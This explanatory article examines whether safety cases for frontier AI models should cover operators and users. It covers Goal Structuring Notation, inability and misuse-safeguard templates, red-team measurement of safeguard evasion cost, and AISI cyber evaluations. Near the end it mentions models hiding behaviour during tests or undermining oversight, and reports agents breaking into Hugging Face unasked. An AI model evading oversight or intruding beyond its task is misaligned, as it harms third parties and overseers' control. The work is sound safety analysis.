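# Should safety cases for frontier AI models cover the organizations and people who use them?

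## What a safety case is, and where users and operators can enter it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways, military equipment and, since the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, tall residential buildings. A regulator or a senior manager reads the case and decides whether the system may go into service. Since 2024, interest has grown in using the same method for frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their day. Most draft cases for such models argue from what the model can or will do, and treat the companies that deploy it, the people who use it and the interfaces between them as background. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether the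 argument should cover these too.

A much-quoted definition of a safety case comes from Defence Standard 00-56, a British standard for military equipment. As quoted in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), it requires the argument and its evidence to show acceptable safety "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case* has "given" in place of "specific". On either wording, nobody can declare a machine safe in general. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so the engineers have to limit the force it applies. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch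 off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

### Origins in nuclear power and offshore oil

Safety cases first appeared in the British nuclear industry. In 1957 a plutonium reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. The country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate followed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Habli and colleagues date the first safety cases to 1965 and connect them with a shift to regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and the companies that build and run the plant work out how to reach it and show that they have.

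The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases late. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosion destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that the operator should have to submit a safety case for each of its installations. Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. From 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, had accepted its safety case.

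The company running the platform writes the case. Wilkinson (2002), an Australian offshore safety official, explains why in *Safety Cases*. Whoever creates a risk should manage it, and only the operator knows the installation well enough to do so. The case has to cover the operator's management as well as its equipment, because disaster investigations almost always find failures in both. Workers have to take part because they know what happens in practice and why. Once the regulator accepts the case, it is an offence for the operator to run the site differently from how the case describes.

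There is less evidence that safety cases prevent accidents than their wide use might suggest. In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE reported on Aberdeen University's interviews at 21 offshore companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Most interviewees thought the important changes since Piper Alpha were in attitudes, procedures and management, more than in hardware. These are managers' opinions, which the regulator commissioned about its own rules. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because the idea seems sound and that there is no conclusive proof that they are useful.

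### Claims, evidence and context

A safety case has four parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes stop the train within 800 metres". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as a test report, an inspection record or observations of people at work. The argument is the reasoning for why that evidence is enough for that claim. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim has to hold.

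Engineers often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) fixes its vocabulary. Claims are "goals" and go in rectangles. References to evidence are "solutions" and go in circles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. An assumption goes in an oval marked with the letter A, and the standard defines it as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A small invented case for an electric kettle in an office kitchen would run as follows:

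- **Goal 1:** The kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in an office kitchen.
  - *Context:* The users are adult staff, and the kettle stands on a level worktop.
  - *Strategy:* Argue over each hazard in turn.
    - *Assumption:* The list of hazards is complete.
    - **Goal 2:** Nobody who touches the kettle gets an electric shock.
      - *Solution:* Insulation test report.
    - **Goal 3:** The kettle switches itself off before it boils dry.
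      - *Solution:* Results of dry-boil tests.
    - **Goal 4:** Staff can pour from a full kettle without scalding themselves.
      - *Solution:* Record of a pouring trial with office staff.

The tree's author claims that Goals 2, 3 and 4 together establish Goal 1. An engineer can settle Goals 2 and 3 on a laboratory bench, but Goal 4 concerns people, so its evidence had to come from people. Users also appear in the context line, which limits whom the case covers. A visiting child falls outside it, so nothing in the case bears on her safety. Under the rules of the notation, a context or an assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches it, without repetition. Much of the argument can therefore depend on one line about users near the top that has no evidence under it. The tree lets readers see and challenge the author's claims, but drawing it proves nothing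 by itself, as stated in the standard.

### A release without a known setting

An AI developer, the organization that trains a model and first releases it, cannot foresee most of the places where the model will be used. Other organizations build it into products and run those products. Each of them is an operator (European law and much writing on AI use the word "deployer"), as is a developer that offers its own chatbot to the public. Users are the people who give the system its inputs or act on its outputs. The interface between users and the model consists of the screens, default settings, warnings, memory and connected tools.

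*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to adapt the old definition to this situation. It keeps the setting, which it calls the scope, as one of four components of a safety case, along with objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope should specify the system and the intended release, including whether the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can then use to run it) or keeps them on its own servers. It should also list the changes that would require a new safety case, such as wider access, and state how long the case is valid, what it assumes, and which uses it excludes.

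In the worked sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the model. The objective is to keep the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. A second AI system monitors the traffic and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to a member of the developer's staff. The sketch includes no comparable detail about the customers. "Operating environment" has come to mean, roughly, who can access the model and how. Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge that when many people use a model for open-ended purposes, nobody can assess every risk scenario individually, and that developers may have to fall back on narrower cases for particular applications.

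Safety engineers have faced a smaller version of this problem. A standard for road vehicles lets a manufacturer analyse a component on its own, before anyone knows which car it will go into. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a flat electric motor for cars. A car might have a motor at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or motors at the rear wheels only. Covering all the variants was harder than analysing one real car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor has possible positions.

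It is also unclear who should draw the system boundary, which separates what a safety case argues about from what it takes as given. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating what lies inside the boundary, what counts as environment and what is out of scope. This is simple for a firm that makes one product and sells it to known buyers. But a frontier AI company may both develop a model and sell services based on it, while its customers retrain the model for their own purposes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that this blurs the roles of producer and user, and that little guidance exists on drawing boundaries in practice.

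### Four treatments, in one pharmacy

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a general-purpose model behind a chat window on its website, where customers can ask about medicines. The chain is the operator, and the users are the customers and the pharmacist who reads the conversations that the software flags. One customer asks what to take for a sore back but does not mention that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The model suggests ibuprofen, which is an ordinary answer to her question, but taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. Whether she is harmed depends on whether the chat includes a question about other medicines, whether she answers it, and whether the pharmacist steps in before she takes the tablets. A safety case can deal with such facts in four ways.

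| Treatment | What the developer's case would contain | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universal claim | "Whoever runs the service and whoever asks, the model does not recommend a medicine that is dangerous for that person." | Tests of the model with many kinds of question, careless and hostile ones included |
| Assumption | "Customers mention the other medicines they take." | None |
| Supported claim | "Customers who use this chat window mention the other medicines they take." | A trial in which customers use the real window |
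| Condition of use | "The operator must obtain a list of the customer's medicines before the model answers." | The pharmacy's tests and records, in its own safety case |

A developer who makes a universal claim doesn't need to know anything about the pharmacy, but a single counterexample in any setting refutes the claim. The claim is hard to defend in the case of the warfarin customer, because the model has no access to what she leaves out. The model could meet it only by questioning every customer and getting true answers, or by never naming a medicine. Universal claims are easier to defend where the harm requires an ability that the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot plan cyberattacks cannot do so for anyone, including a pharmacy's customers.

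Every safety case has to assume something, and labeling the assumptions helps the reviewer. But a case that assumes customers will mention their other medicines reads the same whether nine in ten do or one in ten does.

That number would become known only if the claim were supported with evidence. If the trial showed that most customers skip the question, the pharmacy could make the answer compulsory and run the trial again. This evidence applies only to the window and customers tested, so a redesign or a launch in another country would require a new trial. Someone with access to the customers, usually the operator, also has to provide the evidence.

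A condition of use can be written much like an assumption. Adelard, a British firm that makes software for drawing safety cases, allows an assumption to mark a claim that another party will resolve. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes something similar for linked military systems, where the case for System A may show that A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration. A condition of use adds a named recipient and a duty, so the pharmacy must show, with its own evidence, that it collects the list. If the pharmacy writes no safety case, or nobody checks the one it writes, the developer's condition is again only an assumption.

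The developer might prefer to exclude pharmacies from the scope. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a case could exclude, but add that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent that use. Without that explanation, the exclusion is another assumption, that operators read and follow the terms. A single safety case can combine several approaches, such as a universal claim about weapons and a condition of use about medicines.

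### Three rival answers

One approach starts with the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) begins with "inability" arguments, which aim to show that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with ample computing power. If such an argument succeeds, the developer does not need to list operators and users. The paper also includes a step in which developers justify claims about the setting, for example that companies with permission to retrain the model will follow the terms of service.

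A second group, centred on the University of York, starts its argument from the whole system. Habli and colleagues observe that AI systems usually combine models with ordinary software, hardware and human operators, and they treat the argument about a general-purpose model as one part of a larger case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan add in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that more capable systems are more likely to need a safe organization around them.

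The third answer is to divide the argument between organizations, as is done for hospital software and railway signalling. The developer makes the safety case for the model and gives operators conditions of use. Each operator then makes the case for its own service and shows that it meets those conditions. Barrett and colleagues found that customers of frontier AI would benefit from a safety case for the model that they could build into their own, but that developers do not currently provide one.

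## Two templates for frontier models and the users they assume

A developer whose safety case rests mainly on the model still has to decide how to treat the people around it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues include some of them in the system that their safety cases cover, a "macrosystem" of AI models, ordinary software and humans. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, together with the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the release. They place customers outside the macrosystem, in the "deployment setting" where it operates, which also includes online services and physical infrastructure.

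A complete case has six steps. First, the developer describes the macrosystem and the planned release, such as access for 1,000 test users through a chat console. Second, it lists the outcomes that it must rule out. In the third step, "justify deployment assumptions", the developer supports every claim that does not depend on how the AI behaves. In the last three steps, it divides the macrosystem into small groups of models and people, then estimates the risk from each group alone and from several groups together.

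The third step is meant to justify assumptions, and one of its claims is that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues propose testing this claim by having independent auditors try to break into the developer's systems, but they propose no test of whether companies that retrain the model follow the terms of service. A developer could inspect a sample of the retrained models, or count past breaches of the terms and measure how long it took to notice them. Until somebody does this kind of work, the good conduct of those companies remains an assumption.

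### Why an inability argument can leave users out

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument, using the example of a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he is someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security service vouches that it is safe (deference). Nobody needs to inspect the building or ask who else comes and goes if the robber is an infant, but if he is in jail, it matters how good the locks are and who has the keys.

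An inability argument is therefore a claim about every possible user. If a model doesn't raise any person's chance of carrying out an attack, the developer doesn't need to know how many people use it. Otherwise, the total risk depends on how many people try, how skilled they are, how long they keep going and what stands in their way. A developer who relies on filters is making a claim about what users can get past. A developer who relies on the model's good behaviour has to allow for everything users may type, and Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues warn that users may collectively put far more effort into making a model misbehave than its testers did.

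Even an inability argument has to include some assumptions about users, because nobody can test every setting. The developer appoints a red team, a group of people who play the attacker, and argues that the team is good enough at finding dangerous uses to stand in for real attackers. To show this, the developer has to identify who those attackers might be, what resources they have and how motivated they are. Real attackers may also connect the model to better software than the testers had, so Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. If the model fails even at much easier versions of a dangerous task, the argument can still hold when the developer has misjudged the attackers.

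They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to fail for very capable systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably also have some dangerous abilities.

### The cyber template, from top claim to test result

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, with places for a developer to fill in its own evidence. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, produced the paper with the British government's AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The top claim is that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the system would lack the necessary abilities even without any safeguards. The argument breaks this claim down into claims about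 risk models, then proxy tasks, and finally evaluation settings and results.

A risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the risk models that demand the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a system that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones.

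An appendix ranks seven kinds of attacker, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. A technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, has little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to carry out the attack. One tier up, a "cybersecurity apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience and the same budget. A well-resourced state may spend between $10 million and $1 billion on an operation that lasts years. In this scheme, "uplift" means that the AI raises an attacker to the performance of a higher tier. The developer has to show that a non-expert with the AI still performs worse than an apprentice.

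Nobody can test that on a real power grid, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are safe exercises meant to predict performance on the real thing. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver looks for a hidden string of characters in a practice system. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. The pass mark corresponds to the apprentice's level, and a developer can set it only after measuring how apprentices and non-experts score with only internet search to help them. Without such experiments, experts may estimate the scores. Goemans and colleagues concede that participants in an experiment may differ from criminals in motivation and practical constraints, and that the lack of reliable data on people makes an inability case less credible.

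The evaluation setting then fixes the attacker's tools. The developer may have the model work through the challenges alone or with hints from a person, or may run a trial in which people use it through a chat window. A chat trial represents an attacker who types questions. An attacker who can program may get more out of the model by turning it into an agent, a system that runs commands and acts on the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes more generally that each way of evaluating misuse builds in different assumptions about the attacker.

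These assumptions about users can change a safety case's conclusion. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports a case study in which AI found all nine software flaws with expert assistance and none without it. The assistance drew on months of specialist work, so a beginner could not easily have reproduced it. A safety case based only on tests of the unassisted model would be sound for beginners working alone, but wrong for specialists and for beginners who had been given a specialist's finished tools.

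The lowest level of the template contains the scores and evidence that the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's capabilities. The effort required again depends on the assumed attacker. Modest effort may be enough if the risk model assumes an unskilled person, but if it assumes a state, testers need to use the best known prompts, tools and additional training. A state may still get better results than the testers, since it may have a private collection of undisclosed weaknesses to train the model on.

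The template has no place for the number of attackers. Since uplift means a change of tier, a model that left every apprentice an apprentice but let each one attack a hundred companies instead of one would pass. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and leave larger and more frequent attacks to future research. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include the missing quantity. For each kind of attack, they calculate expected yearly harm as

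*expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success*

and compare the result with and without AI. If AI leads to five times as many attempts while the other two terms stay the same, expected harm is five times as high, although nobody has become more skilled.

### The organization in the cyber template

The cyber template covers the developer's own organization in two places, both because it affects whether a reader can trust the test scores. The developer's testers may face commercial pressure to choose tasks the model does badly at, so the evidence can include outside checks on the choice of tasks. An audit of the developer's quality management can also help show that the testing was thorough.

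The template also addresses attacks of a kind nobody has seen, for which there can be no proxy tasks. The developer promises to monitor how others use the system, to revise the safety case when something new appears, and to take the system offline in an emergency. The evidence is proof that monitoring is in place, along with written procedures for the revision and the shutdown. Goemans and colleagues note that this plan could fail because harm may occur before the monitors can react, or because a company has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A written procedure cannot show what managers will do when a shutdown would cost the company most of its revenue. The paper leaves the remedy to whoever writes a full safety case.

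In *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, its announcement of the paper, AISI wrote that a full safety case for a current system "would also include sociotechnical arguments", such as arguments that the organization has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. *Safety cases at AISI*, the institute's outline of its research plans, also lists evidence about the setting of the release and about organization within the AI company. The institute therefore agrees in principle with safety engineers who criticize cases that stop at the model. But the template gives tests, thresholds and possible failures only for the model's abilities, and contains just a promise of future research on safety culture and staff training.

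### What recent models have done to the argument

In the same announcement, AISI wrote that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's results approach the danger threshold. The leading models have since gone far past the threshold in the template's example. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, sorts its challenges by four of the template's tiers: non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Anthropic's model solved 73 per cent of the expert challenges, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours, and it did so in three of ten attempts.

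A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished the simulation in six of ten attempts. It also solved all six of the institute's longest individual tasks every time, although each would take an expert more than eight hours and AISI had limited the amount of text the model could process. These results matter for the logic of an inability argument as well as for the level of risk, because the argument needs an upper limit on what a model can do, and a test that the model always passes gives only a lower limit.

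AISI then built harder tests. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, it reported on a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not describe the versions that the public can use. But an inability argument has to hold with safeguards off, so the developer of models like these can no longer claim that nobody could get dangerous help from them. It has to argue instead about what actual users can obtain from the protected version.

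Inability arguments remain in use for weaker models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes the model's results on 50 cyber challenges, 40 on single skills and 10 on long tasks, as "competent but clearly bounded". Beam's developers also removed operational attack material from the training data and trained the model to refuse, so they did not rely on inability alone. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), the critical threshold is the ability to let a non-expert find and exploit high-value weaknesses beyond what public tools already allow. Because this threshold refers to a user, applying it requires deciding what a non-expert knows and which tools they can already find.

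### A safety case for a capable model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant too capable for an inability argument. Without safeguards, it would be of real help to someone planning large-scale harm. The developer keeps the model on its own servers because it could not enforce most of the safeguards on copies that people run themselves. It trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters questions and answers, checks customers' identities, suspends or bans suspicious accounts, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report weaknesses in these safeguards, and fixes the weaknesses daily.

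In abbreviated form, the main claims are:

- **C0:** The assistant does not increase the risk of a certain class of harm above a threshold, T.
  - **C1:** The only way in which it could do so is by helping novices along one particular pathway.
  - **C2:** As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its policies, the risk from novices on that pathway stays below T.
  - **C3:** The safeguards stay in place and keep working.

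T is an amount of expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage per year. The paper does not specify its value or the kind of harm.

In this safety case, a novice is a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. An "attempt" begins once a novice has spent more than two weeks trying to cause the harm. C1 is an inability claim about everyone else, and it requires that the assistant give no dangerous help to trained specialists or well-funded groups. The evidence for C1 is the judgement of experts who have looked at the model's test results. If they are wrong and a professional gains as much from the assistant as a novice does, the rest of the safety case does not apply to that professional.

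Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues give no source for the $30,000 figure. The amateurs in the cyber template have $1,000. The two documents deal with different harms, which may explain part of the gap, but a developer who switched from one definition to the other would be assessing a different population. Several of the cyber template's tiers come from a classification by the research organization RAND. Anterola and colleagues point out that this classification described people trying to steal model weights from AI companies, so it was not designed to describe a chatbot's customers.

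### How the developer tests people it cannot observe

Most of the argument depends on C2. The developer has to find out how much effort a novice would need to get past the safeguards, but has no novices to study. It therefore gives a red team harmful requests that experts consider representative of the pathway, and records how many useful answers each member obtains and how long they take to get them. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call the result a "safeguard evasion cost" curve.

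The curve is evidence about novices only if the red team is at least as capable as they are. The developer claims that the red team's members are on average more competent than novices and have at least the same resources and information. It hires them for their technical skill, pays them well for success, and gives them no shares in the company, since owning shares might tempt them to let the product pass. In the terms of the pharmacy example, this is a supported claim about users. The evidence comes from the red team rather than from users, and its members are chosen so that any error should make the safeguards look weaker than they are.

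Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to examine the other safeguards. In the main test, the red team keeps its accounts, and the developer adds time to the team's record whenever the system would have banned a member. A second team determines how much time to add by measuring how long the identity checks would delay a banned user trying to return. Experts then adjust the figure to account for illegal methods that the testers are not allowed to use.

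This reasoning works best when each account belongs to one person. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example ran the assistant for its customers under a single business account. The developer could ban the chain, which would cut off every customer, but it could not ban one suspicious customer whose identity only the chain knows. The chain would have to check identities and close individual accounts itself, and the developer would need to make this a condition of use. In the case that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues present, there is no such operator and the developer deals with its users directly.

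### From hours of effort to expected harm

Knowing that the safeguards cost an attacker, say, six months does not settle whether the risk is acceptable. That depends on whether attackers have six months. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues therefore add an "uplift model" with two main inputs. A time-cost curve gives a novice's probability of success after a certain amount of time. A "willingness to pay" distribution describes how much time novices invest before they stop, so the payment in question is time. The extra expected harm from the assistant is

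*U = a × D × ∫ [p₁(t) − p₀(t)] f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* the expected damage from a success. The functions *p₁(t)* and *p₀(t)* give the probability of success after time *t*, with the protected assistant and with no assistant, and *f(t)* is the distribution of the time that people invest. The integral is the average change in the probability of success over everyone who tries. (The paper's own formula for the case with no assistant contains the curve for the unprotected assistant, evidently a slip.)

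Safeguards enter the formula as a delay. If a novice would have reached a 2 per cent chance of success after 18 months with the unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add six months, the novice reaches it after two years. The same delay is a much greater obstacle to people who would give up after a few months than to people who will continue for years.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the users. Suppose the threshold is $20 million of extra expected harm per year, there are 20 attempts a year, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. People belong to one of three groups.

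| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with the protected assistant | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 2 years | 5% | 1% | 2% | 1 point |

The average change is 0.85 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.06 percentage points, or 0.0006 as a probability. The extra expected harm is 20 × 0.0006 × $1 billion = $12 million a year. This is below the threshold, so the developer may release the assistant.

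If 40 people try each year instead of 20 and nothing else changes, the extra harm doubles to $24 million, which is above the threshold. The harm crosses the threshold between 33 and 34 attempts a year.

If the number of attempts stays at 20 but 15 per cent of people instead continue for two years and 75 per cent stop after a month, the average change rises to 0.16 percentage points and the extra harm to $32 million. With the middle group held at 10 per cent, the assistant crosses the threshold if more than 9 per cent of people persist for two years. The model, the filters and the red team's results are the same in all three versions.

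### Where the numbers about users come from

In the paper's scheme, experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts and the time people invest. The safety case lists this evidence as "Expert assessment". These estimates are more than assumptions in the strict sense, since somebody has considered the question and can explain the answer. But there are few lone attackers to study, so experts may reasonably give very different estimates.

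Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false but say a developer can choose each one so that it overstates the risk. In the invented example, a cautious developer might enter 40 attempts a year because it cannot rule that number out. It would then have to withhold the assistant or strengthen the safeguards, even if the true number were 20. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations may burden companies for no reason.

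Two of the assumptions are that the number of attempts stays the same from year to year and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Together they rule out the possibility that a helpful assistant encourages more people to try. The formula used by Anterola and colleagues allows for this, since the number of attempts in it can differ with and without AI.

### One month to respond

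Users can also change after release, when far more people are looking for weaknesses than the red team could include. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues give the developer three policies: test the assistant before release, keep testing it for as long as it is available, and act within one month if the forecast risk is heading above T. The developer may improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

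Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. To test whether it might be short enough, they simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the threshold, because a novice's project takes a long time even with full help. A month would be too slow for a harm that a person could cause within days, and they leave such cases to future work. The simulation also assumes that the failure changes neither the number nor the timing of attempts. News of the failure might well attract more people, and in the calculation above a doubling was enough to cross the threshold.

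The promise to act within a month and C3 are both claims about the developer's organization, and the main evidence for both is the developer's own policy. C3 also rests on the judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards, but it contains no comparable evidence about managers inside the company who might want to relax them. The paper recommends that developers rehearse their response before release. Records of how long each drill took would make the promise a supported claim.

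Better evidence about users is possible too. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would need to know to judge a restricted release, including how often identity checks accept the wrong person, monitoring misses misuse, and outsiders take over legitimate accounts. Using their own rough estimates for a model at the level of Mythos Preview, they calculate that restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to keep extra expected harm below $1 billion a year. They propose this figure as a target for audits and do not claim that any existing scheme meets it. To check whether a scheme does, an auditor would need records from the organization that runs the service.

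## The York proposal for a safety case of the whole system

Records of that kind describe an organization and its customers, and the two templates have little room for them. Habli and colleagues at the University of York have proposed a structure that does, called the BIG argument, short for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Anyone who uses it has to weigh safety against other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness, and connect social claims with technical ones. It is grounded in the older practice of safety engineering, which starts by finding out where and how people will use a system.

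The proposal builds on a distinction that McDermid and colleagues draw between downstream and upstream safety. Downstream work assesses a system in its setting, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Upstream work concerns properties of a model that matter before anyone has chosen a use for it, such as the ability to evade human control or to give instructions for making bombs. The frontier templates are upstream work. Habli and colleagues consider upstream work essential, but they see major gaps between this work and the more immediate risks that arise when companies build general-purpose models into safety-critical products.

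### The four modules

A module in Goal Structuring Notation is a self-contained part of an argument that other parts can refer to. The BIG argument has four kinds, and the lower ones support those above them:

- **Ethics:** The benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on human autonomy fall fairly on everyone affected.
  - **AI system:** The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life.
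    - **Purpose-specific model:** The model meets the safety requirements that follow from its role in the system.
    - **General-purpose model:** The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes.

The ethics module draws on four principles from medicine: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and acting justly. Its author has to support each one and then justify the trade-offs between them. No group may carry the risks of a system without sharing in its benefits. The paper gives the example of a robot that helps people dress at home. It could give an elderly person more independence, but it has to monitor her while she is partly undressed. A support team can also check whether the robot is working properly. Closer monitoring might reveal a fault sooner but would intrude more on her privacy. Testing the robot's model cannot determine how much privacy she should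 give up to have faults found sooner.

Autonomy also affects safety directly. If a hospital relies on its staff to overrule software when it is wrong, but junior doctors are afraid to do so, this safeguard is weaker than it appears in the hospital's safety case.

The system module is where the safety case makes claims about operators and users. Whoever writes it defines the operating context, identifies what could go wrong there, derives safety requirements and shows that the system meets them. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that detects wildfires. It could miss a fire, or report one that does not exist and leave crews unavailable for a real one. The service must therefore identify 95 per cent of the active fires its instrument captures, locate each within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It must also send no more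 false alerts than the existing service's average of 52 a month. The people who set such figures have to know how fire crews work, because accuracy on test images does not show how late an alert can arrive and still be useful.

Defining the context also means finding out what people actually do. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. Under the standard procedure, nurses should always have a written prescription before giving a drug. In emergencies, doctors may give the instruction verbally and write the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription every time would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

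The system module has one branch for the defined context and another for operation outside it, which would cover the visiting child whom the kettle case left out. If the pharmacy chain defines its context as adults asking about their own medicines while a pharmacist is on duty, it would also have to show what happens when a parent asks about a baby or when the pharmacist has gone home. The chat window might stop naming medicines at closing time and give the number of an emergency line instead. Aviation engineers do something similar when they have software monitor an AI component and switch to a simpler conventional one if performance drops. Such measures work only for situations outside the context that somebody has foreseen or that the software can detect.

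The requirements for a model trained for one job come from the system around it. In the paper's example, the model recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of the drugs raises blood pressure, and suddenly changing its dose can cause serious harm. In 2,160 recorded cases, clinicians made a large change between consecutive doses 3 per cent of the time, while the first version of the model recommended one 35 per cent of the time. After the researchers added a penalty for large changes and altered the model's inputs, its rate fell to 8 per cent. They knew what to penalize because they had started from a clinical hazard. The model's rate is still more than twice the clinicians', so whether it is acceptable depends on who checks its recommendations, which the system module also has to cover.

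Each example illustrates one part of the BIG argument, and none applies all four modules to the same system. Habli and colleagues call for case studies of real AI systems. Until these exist, the argument is a design that nobody has shown to work as a whole.

### What the general-purpose module can claim

In the general-purpose module, the developer addresses each worrying capability with one or more of the four kinds of argument that Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues distinguish. Habli and colleagues compare such capabilities to what safety engineers call a "particular risk", such as a bird strike, which can damage several aircraft systems at once, whatever their functions. Similarly, a model that hides its behaviour during tests or undermines oversight is a concern in both a hospital and a bank. Habli and colleagues want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not behave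 like this, but not to label the behaviour safe or unsafe, because nobody can judge safety until the setting is chosen. The module's top claim goes further than this principle allows, because whether a capability causes an unacceptable outcome depends on who can use it and what obstacles they face.

A footnote further limits the module by stating that a general-purpose model cannot "on its own" produce harm. For example, a model could help a non-expert develop a known biological threat, but harm would follow only if the non-expert had hostile intentions and the resources to use the knowledge.

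This is reasonable for a model that answers questions, but harder to defend for an agent. In one sense the statement is true of any model, because a file of weights does nothing until somebody runs it. An agent also needs tools, passwords and usually a network connection, and an organization decides whether to provide them. But in the biological example, the person has the intention and does the work, while the model provides knowledge. An agent can do the work itself, and it can cause harm while carrying out a task given in good faith. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. Barrett and colleagues cite the incident as evidence of stealth and situational awareness.

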